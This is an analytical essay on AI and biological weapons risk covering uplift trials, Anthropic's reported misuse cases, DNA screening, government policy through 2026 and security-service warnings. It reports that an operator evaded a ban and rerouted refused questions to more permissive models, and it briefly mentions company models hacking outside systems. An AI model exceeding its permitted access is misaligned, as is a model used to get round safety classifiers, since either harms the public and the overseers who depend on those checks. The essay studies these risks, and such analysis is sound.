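A large gain in knowledge can produce only a small gain in laboratory success. Suppose a novice needs both sound advice and laboratory skill, and only one in ten novices has the skill. If AI doubles the chance of getting sound advice from 30 to 60 percent, the share who succeed rises from 3 to 6 percent. In a trial with 75 people in each group, that means about two successes in one group and four or five in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But if a thousand people were trying, there would be 30 more successes. An effect too small to detect in a trial can therefore still matter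 to a government, depending on how many people would make the attempt.

### The tacit-knowledge objection

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of weapons programs, had argued long before chatbots that information is not the main obstacle to making biological weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists to argue that much of the necessary skill belongs to particular teams, and that even Soviet institutes with another institute's written procedures had trouble reproducing its results. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Vogel found that the American scientists who made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence in 2002 had depended on techniques their laboratory had refined over many years. Commentators had taken the work as proof that anyone with the sequence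 could do the same.

If this is right, a would-be attacker using AI would still face most of the difficulty. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists similarly concluded that current forms of AI were unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons in the next few years.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that experts have overstated how much of the work cannot be put into words. Using poliovirus, the same example, they judged that models available in 2024 could accurately guide someone through making live virus from purchased DNA. They also cited the Norwegian terrorist who taught himself to make the explosives for his 2011 attack. The bomb is a weak comparison because, as Danzig pointed out about Aum Shinrikyo, recipes work better for chemistry than for growing bacteria. Brent and McKelvey also assessed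 the models' instructions without having a novice carry them out.

The designers of the Active Site trial expected growing cells to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. Five of these novices completed all three central tasks using only the internet. Tacit knowledge is therefore a weaker barrier to individual standard procedures than many experts thought. But the organizers provided the building, equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel were writing about whole programs, where handling all of this is a large part of the problem.

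AI may also make up for some of the missing skill by helping to diagnose failed experiments, as a mentor would. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that models gave better troubleshooting advice than people with doctorates. It also found that novices with AI were almost five times as likely as novices with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus.

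AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with software tools, might take over more of the work. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot, and the robot assembled DNA correctly. Another system, BioMARS, grew cells about as well as a person could. A beginner using such robots would need less manual skill. But for now, someone has to own, supply and maintain them, and a company that rents out a robotic laboratory can check its customers.

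### People who already know biology

Most of the trials involved novices, partly because novices are numerous and companies worry about the consequences if even a few could make a weapon. But a trained biologist starts much closer to success and can ask better questions. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training to benefit more than complete beginners, and experts to gain mainly in speed and breadth. AI may add relatively little to a state program, but if the program is already capable, that could do more harm than a large improvement to an incompetent individual.

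Anthropic has tested people with doctorates, though only on written work. In a 2025 task about reconstructing a virus, those using Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high as those with only the internet. In 2026 the company reported that biologists with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic scenario, compared with 0.37 for those without it. Graders considered none of the plans fully workable. These gains are clearer than those in OpenAI's 2024 study, but a laboratory trial with experienced biologists would be much more informative.

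### Where the thresholds stand

In late 2026, company policies distinguish between helping people make known weapons and helping them invent new ones. OpenAI's first framework rated both kinds of help as High. The April 2025 version still rates help with known threats as High, but it rates helping experts develop highly dangerous new threats as Critical. The Critical rating also covers a model that can complete the whole process without a human. Anthropic similarly assesses new chemical and biological weapons separately in a risk report.

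Concern has moved toward new weapons and skilled users. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic said that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer give that assurance for its current models. It therefore released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions. Its earlier classifiers had mainly kept novices from information about known weapons. Under the broader restrictions, more legitimate biologists will have their questions blocked.

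AI models built for biology add to this concern. Scientists have used such models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. Chan and colleagues note that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory.

Outsiders still struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a company's threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company did badly at stating how much risk it would accept, often relying on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure.

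In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried to replace such wording with a common minimum threshold based on expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a success would do. The harm due to AI is this total with AI minus the total without it. They could make rough estimates for cyberattacks, which are common and leave records of losses, but concluded that the evidence on biology was too thin to support any number. Trials can help estimate the chance of success, but not how many people would try or how many would die.

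### Anthropic's five cases

Until September 2026, the public evidence about AI and biological weapons consisted almost entirely of tests. That month Anthropic described five cases in which real users had done biological work that worried the company:

| Subject | What Claude did | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Later helped edit research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
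| Adapting highly lethal bird flu to mammals | Helped plan studies and analyze data over several weeks | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models |
| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Animal venoms, mainly for new medicines | Helped build a catalog and design software | Mostly did not block it |
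| Redesigning toxins for a national research program | Helped with the redesign and with deliberately vague progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, as calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Anthropic was more cautious, writing that the people involved were working scientists and that it was not asserting that they meant harm. All five projects could have had peaceful purposes, such as better vaccines or painkillers. The bird flu work resembles ferret studies that scientists once conducted openly in the United States and the Netherlands.

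The users behaved suspiciously. They hid their locations to get around Anthropic's ban on customers in certain countries, and one wanted the identity of the toxins kept vague even in official reports. But a scientist in a banned country has to hide their location to use Claude, whatever the research is for. In one of the more worrying cases, the applicants for the chikungunya grant appeared to be civilians but named a military research institute as the site of the work. Military institutes also do defensive research, so this is a reason to investigate but far from proof.

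The cases also provide little evidence of uplift. They had no comparison group, and most of these people were trained scientists who could have continued without Claude. Anthropic judged that its models had mainly provided clerical help to the bird flu project. The company chose notable examples, so the cases cannot show how common such work is. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered hostile, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the countries and laboratories, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation. Anthropic said the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat assisted by Claude.

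The safeguard classifiers worked fairly well on the kind of virus research they were designed to catch, but poorly on toxins and other subjects where the same request might come from a drug developer or a weapons maker. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its models' most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it had checked.

Checks by a single company are limited. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the service that had carried the chikungunya request, but the operator returned within days. The operator then changed the software so that questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models.

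## 2023 to 2026: governments and security services turn to AI and biology

From 2023, several governments tried to set common rules for every AI developer in their territory, which no single company could do. Much of what they produced was voluntary, and the most important early American rule lasted less than 15 months.

### The 2023 order and the first institutes

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots but might do more to help someone design a pathogen.

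A limit based on computing is easy to apply because developers know how much they have used, but it does not measure how dangerous a model is. It also goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency doubles every year, as Amodei told the Senate in 2023, a biological model that needed 10^23 operations to train that year would need about an eighth as many in 2026, and its developer would not have had to report it even if the order had survived.

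The order also led to a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. They found in March 2025 that no AI tool could yet design a new virus. By the end of that year, scientists had used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting duty ended with it.

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The British government also launched an AI Safety Institute at the summit, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot stop a release.

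The United States set up a similar body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These institutes have outlasted the rules of 2023, but their funding is not assured. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* pointed out that the Trump administration's plans relied on CAISI, while its proposed budget cuts threatened the center.

### Screening DNA orders

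Biden's order also told officials to write rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Someone who has used AI to design a virus still needs the DNA, and most people would have to buy it. In 2017 two Canadian scientists announced that they had recreated the extinct horsepox virus for about $100,000, using DNA fragments ordered by mail. They wanted to improve vaccines and cancer treatments, but the work alarmed biosecurity experts because horsepox is a close relative of smallpox.

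The White House published its screening framework in April 2024. Scientists with federal money would have to buy from suppliers that checked their orders and customers. This gave suppliers a commercial reason to screen but did not order them to, and private buyers could still use suppliers that didn't. The requirement was due to take effect in late April 2025. On May 5, Trump restricted gain-of-function research and, in the same order, told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

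In October 2024, Britain published guidance that recommends screening both customers and orders. The guidance is voluntary, but the government says it could still make it mandatory, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

In August 2026 Sherwood-Randall and colleagues were still asking for mandatory screening in the United States. They also wanted sellers of benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, to check who their customers were. That October, Raj Panjabi noted in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026) that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not advanced since January.

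Even a universal screening requirement would have a weakness, because much screening compares orders with lists of known dangers. CSIS counted 63 agents and toxins on the main American list and about 150 once export controls are included. If an AI tool designed a new one, a screener relying on the main list might miss it. Designing one was well beyond the AI systems of 2025, but CSIS thought that ability might be closer than it seemed.

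Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want screeners to consider what a sequence does as well as whether it is on a list. This could catch new designs but would also produce more false alarms. Suppose one order in 100,000 is dangerous and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless orders. Staff would then examine about 1,000 harmless orders for each dangerous one. Checking customers reduces this work, since a university laboratory with a known project needs less scrutiny than an unknown buyer.

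### The Action Plan and state laws

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology to advise it on the field's military and economic importance. In its April 2025 report, the commission focused on the danger that the United States could lose its lead in biotechnology to China, and asked for at least $15 billion over five years. On biosecurity, it called for early detection of as wide a range of threats as possible.

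Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. His administration opposed most new AI regulation but made a partial exception for biology. The plan called for stricter screening of DNA orders, a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, and government tests of AI models for biological and other security risks. CSIS thought these proposals were a promising start but largely lacked detail. The plan remains the administration's stated policy, but agencies and Congress have to turn its recommendations into requirements.

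California went further with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law also protects employees who report such dangers.

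Companies still write their own frameworks under SB 53, so a weak one can be legal. But a company that breaks its published promises can now be fined up to $1 million per violation. For any company large enough to face the law's full requirements, that is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so the publicity may worry it more than the fine. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal them. New York's governor signed a law similar to SB 53 the same month.

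| Measure | What it asks for | Who must comply | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Reports on large models and their safety tests | AI developers | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | International cooperation on AI risks | Nobody | A statement of intent |
| US screening framework, April 2024 | Buying DNA only from suppliers that screen | Scientists with federal funding | Trump ordered its revision or replacement in May 2025 |
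| UK screening guidance, October 2024 | Checks on DNA orders and customers | Nobody | Voluntary |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Stricter screening and government testing | Nobody directly | Current policy, dependent on agencies and Congress |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | A published safety framework and incident reports | The largest AI developers | In effect since January 2026 |

Since August 2025, the European Union's broader AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The code of practice that helps companies comply lists chemical and biological weapons among those risks.

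### COVID-19 in the advice of 2026

Several people who had worked on COVID-19 policy later advised on AI and biology. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who had been Biden's homeland security adviser, produced a Harvard report on the subject. Ashish Jha, who coordinated Biden's pandemic response, helped write its section on detection, and Beth Cameron contributed to its work on attribution, or establishing whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate.

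The report's detection proposals closely match the testing failures of 2020. It proposes routine wastewater checks and genetic sequencing that can detect any pathogen in a sample, even a new one, without a doctor having to suspect the right disease. It also recommends long-term contracts with a network of laboratories and sequencing companies, so that the country would not depend on a single test again.

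Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund to break the cycle of panic and neglect. It would pay for monitoring over several years and release emergency money automatically when an outbreak met certain conditions. Officials would not have to wait for Congress, which the health department would have had to do in the Crimson Contagion exercise. But Congress would still have to create the fund, and it declined to pay for most of the 2021 pandemic plan.

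The report recommends federal rules for AI models above set levels of computing power and biological capability. Developers would have to test these models before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. Companies that accepted independent audits could get tax credits or some protection from lawsuits. It also recommends that safety rules cover every laboratory, including "cloud labs", where customers send instructions over the internet and robots do the experiments. AI could make cloud labs more useful to people without practical laboratory skills.

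The report calls its strategy "deterrence by resilience" and argues that older forms of deterrence, by denial and by punishment, are no longer enough. But resilience here has the same main purpose as deterrence by denial, which is to persuade an enemy that an attack will fail. The report mostly adds more ways to make an attack fail, from screening DNA to recovering quickly.

RAND reached a similar conclusion the same month. Its report, which Owens (2026) described in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, proposes nine measures to restrict dangerous information, block access to materials, detect misuse and deter attackers. The deterrents include public health preparedness. Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed."

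Preparedness can deter only attackers who know about it, and it may not deter someone who would settle for a few hundred deaths. Natural outbreaks alone would still justify better disease monitoring.

### The cost of restricting data

RAND and Harvard want tighter control of the biological data that could help train dangerous AI models. Scientists have good reasons to worry about such controls. The developers of AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work that depended on protein structures scientists had shared freely for decades. Guerra acknowledged the value of this openness and proposed tiered access, with most data staying public and only legitimate scientists able to use the datasets most vulnerable to misuse.

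A tiered system would need someone to decide who is legitimate. A well-known university could probably prove its legitimacy in a day, while a new company, or a scientist in a poor country who doesn't belong to a recognized institution, might wait months. Restrictions could also slow work on an outbreak, when scientists need viral data most.

Restricting data helps less when much of it is already public. The developers of Evo, an AI model trained on genomes, left some viral data out of its training for safety, but according to CSIS, users were able to add harmful viral data back with further training. Withholding data therefore gives little protection if anyone can download both the model and the missing data. The case for restriction is stronger for dangerous data that scientists have not yet produced or published, such as results from new experiments on what makes a virus spread, because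 copies cannot be recalled once the data is online.

AI companies face a similar choice about access. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attached to 14 intended targets, an important step in developing drugs. But the company did not make this ability generally available in its most capable model. Owens reported that the company thought such skills would likely lead to both faster drug development and more dangerous research.

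### The Security Council, September 23

On September 23, 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, which France had called, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Speaking by video link, Amodei asked governments to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked them to work out how to verify what models can do and to agree on common testing standards.

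Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, reported that Britain and France supported international rules. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it led the G20 group of large economies the following year. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected this approach, saying that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure".

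The ban would change less than it might appear to, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop biological weapons by any method, including AI. It might still be useful if it gave governments specific duties, such as making developers test their models and report attempts at misuse. It is also one of the easier AI agreements to imagine, since no government openly defends biological weapons.

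Amodei's proposal to verify what models can do is more ambitious and much harder to carry out. Although inspectors can test a model that a company gives them, they cannot test one that a government keeps secret or see what someone asks a downloaded model on a private computer. Verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention has been similarly difficult for half a century.

Exactly a year earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Kratsios's speech did not necessarily contradict this, since he objected to new global structures and the convention already exists. But the United States can veto any binding Council resolution, so his objection makes a new international regulator very unlikely while Trump is in office.

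### The risk from perception

Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington the day after the Council meeting. That day, Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative warned in *Trump-Xi Summit* that what governments believe about AI and biological weapons may be as dangerous as what AI can do.

Paxton noted that biological weapons are cheap and potentially devastating but slow and unpredictable, so most states have little reason to want them. That could change if a state thinks its rival is getting them. American politicians and AI executives often say that the United States must stay ahead in AI and keep China from sharing the gains. Some also say that AI could become powerful enough to end humanity. Chinese leaders who hear both claims may conclude that the United States is preparing to threaten them, and may reconsider what weapons they need. If they respond with secret defensive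 research, American officials may mistake it for a weapons program.

Ken Alibek, a Soviet weapons official, said he had believed during the Cold War that the Americans were hiding a biological weapons program, until he toured their former sites in 1991. The belief was false, but it helped him justify his own work.

Paxton's argument rests on how leaders tend to interpret ambiguous signals, and he offered no evidence that China's government had changed its view of biological weapons. His argument is a good reason for the two governments to talk. Before the summit, the US Treasury secretary said they had discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Paxton's argument is a weaker reason to stop publishing evidence of misuse, because a government that hears nothing may imagine something worse.

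Paxton wrote that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's purpose, a problem that also affects Anthropic's five cases. If readers take such cases as proof of foreign weapons programs, an ambiguous report could encourage the rivalry he describes.

### The White House accord

On September 29, six days after the Security Council meeting, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord also covers current models.

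*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use for dangerous abilities and behavior, including risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry. A separate internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outsider should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

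Compared with the voluntary commitments of July 2023, the main additions are the outside audit of a company's controls and the role of the board. The board could matter when executives disregard safety staff. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from safety staff and auditors might have acted on those warnings, but only if its members were willing to overrule the executives.

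The accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signers agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows for possible laws later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

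The accord's largest gap is that it names no level of danger at which a company must act. An auditor can confirm that a company detects when its own threshold is reached, but the company will still pass if it set that threshold too high. California's law also lets companies choose the threshold, but under that law a company can be punished for ignoring its own published policy, whereas a company that ignores the accord risks only embarrassment.

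### Panjabi's triggers

Panjabi criticized the accord for leaving companies to decide when a risk had become serious. He wanted governments to agree in advance on specific warning signs and how to respond to each, an idea he based on a decision he had made at the White House.

In 2023 the White House Situation Room reported that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. If the virus was spreading between people, the government would need to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

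Before the alert, Panjabi and his colleagues had agreed that the sign to watch for was sustained spread from person to person. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those from earlier years. The number of cases was not unusually high, so Panjabi told the adviser that the president did not need to know yet, and no pandemic followed.

Most H5N1 alerts come to nothing whatever officials do, so one good outcome does not prove that the rule was right. The rule also differs from the Independent Panel's advice to assume from the start that a new respiratory disease is spreading between people. Both can be sensible. H5N1 had infected people occasionally since 1997 without starting a pandemic, so two cases in one family were weak evidence of a change. Officials had no such record for the coronavirus in January 2020.

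Waiting for proof can still be expensive. Suppose early action costs $5 billion and would prevent $500 billion of damage if a pandemic has begun. Acting is then worthwhile, on average, if the chance of a pandemic is above 1 percent. The emergency-room check was so useful because it was quick and cheap and could raise or lower that probability before anyone spent billions.

Panjabi proposed three triggers for AI:

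| Warning sign | What Panjabi says it requires |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgment | Independent testing of models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-designed sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Ways to mark and trace the output of biological design tools |
| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers |

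These signs are well chosen because all three concern moving from computer work to laboratory work. Panjabi was answering Bill Gates, who had warned in September that AI had crossed a threshold in its ability to help with a biological attack. Panjabi agreed, but complained that there had been no response because nobody had decided beforehand what it should be. He thought the next important question was whether AI could help someone turn a design into a living virus.

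The paired actions are less convincing as responses, because officials would need most of them already in place to notice the warning signs. For example, they could not trace an AI-designed sequence to its source unless the design tool had marked it beforehand. The proposal is therefore mostly a good argument for adopting these measures now.

Officials in the Cambodian case also faced a clear decision about whether to brief the president and start spending. An equivalent rule for AI might require a developer to limit a model's biological abilities to verified users within 30 days if a controlled trial found that the model doubled novices' success at a set of laboratory tasks. Someone would have to run the trial and have the power to enforce the limit. In 2023 officials in one building held the equivalent responsibilities, but the United States has not assigned them to anyone for AI.

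### MI5's new center

On October 13, 2026, Ken McCallum, head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. The centre is based at MI5 and draws on other agencies, including the AI Security Institute. Its staff combine intelligence from all sources to "separate the bluster from the realities", as Khanna (2026) reported in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*.

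Many of the threats in McCallum's speech were already happening, such as sabotage by criminals paid by Russia. MI5 had also caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their scouting and attack methods. McCallum said his greatest concern about AI misuse was terrorists using it to develop biological weapons, or even to create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). But he described this threat as "not yet realized", in the words of Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*.

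CNN's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reported that McCallum worried in particular that AI might make low-skilled attackers more capable if governments failed to set effective limits. AI developers had been testing for this since 2023. McCallum's concern shows that a major security service takes the possibility seriously, but he gave no public evidence that it had happened. The agencies and companies also share some information. The AI Security Institute supplies MI5 with expertise and tests the companies' models, so when a company, the institute and MI5 all express concern, they may be relying on the same test results.

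Security services such as MI5 are among the few organizations with evidence about how many people want to cause mass death, which laboratory trials cannot provide. McCallum mentioned, for example, that investigating a 13-year-old right-wing extremist had helped a foreign partner prevent a lethal attack. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), extremism expert Farah Pandith welcomed the new center but thought McCallum had said too little about how social media algorithms radicalize young people. If she is right, the number of potential attackers could grow even if AI models became no more capable.

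The center's conclusions about intent rest on secret sources, so outsiders will find them hard to judge. British and American intelligence agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and few people outside government could check their claims before the invasion. The center could publish its assumptions and the results of its technical tests without naming informants or giving attackers useful instructions.
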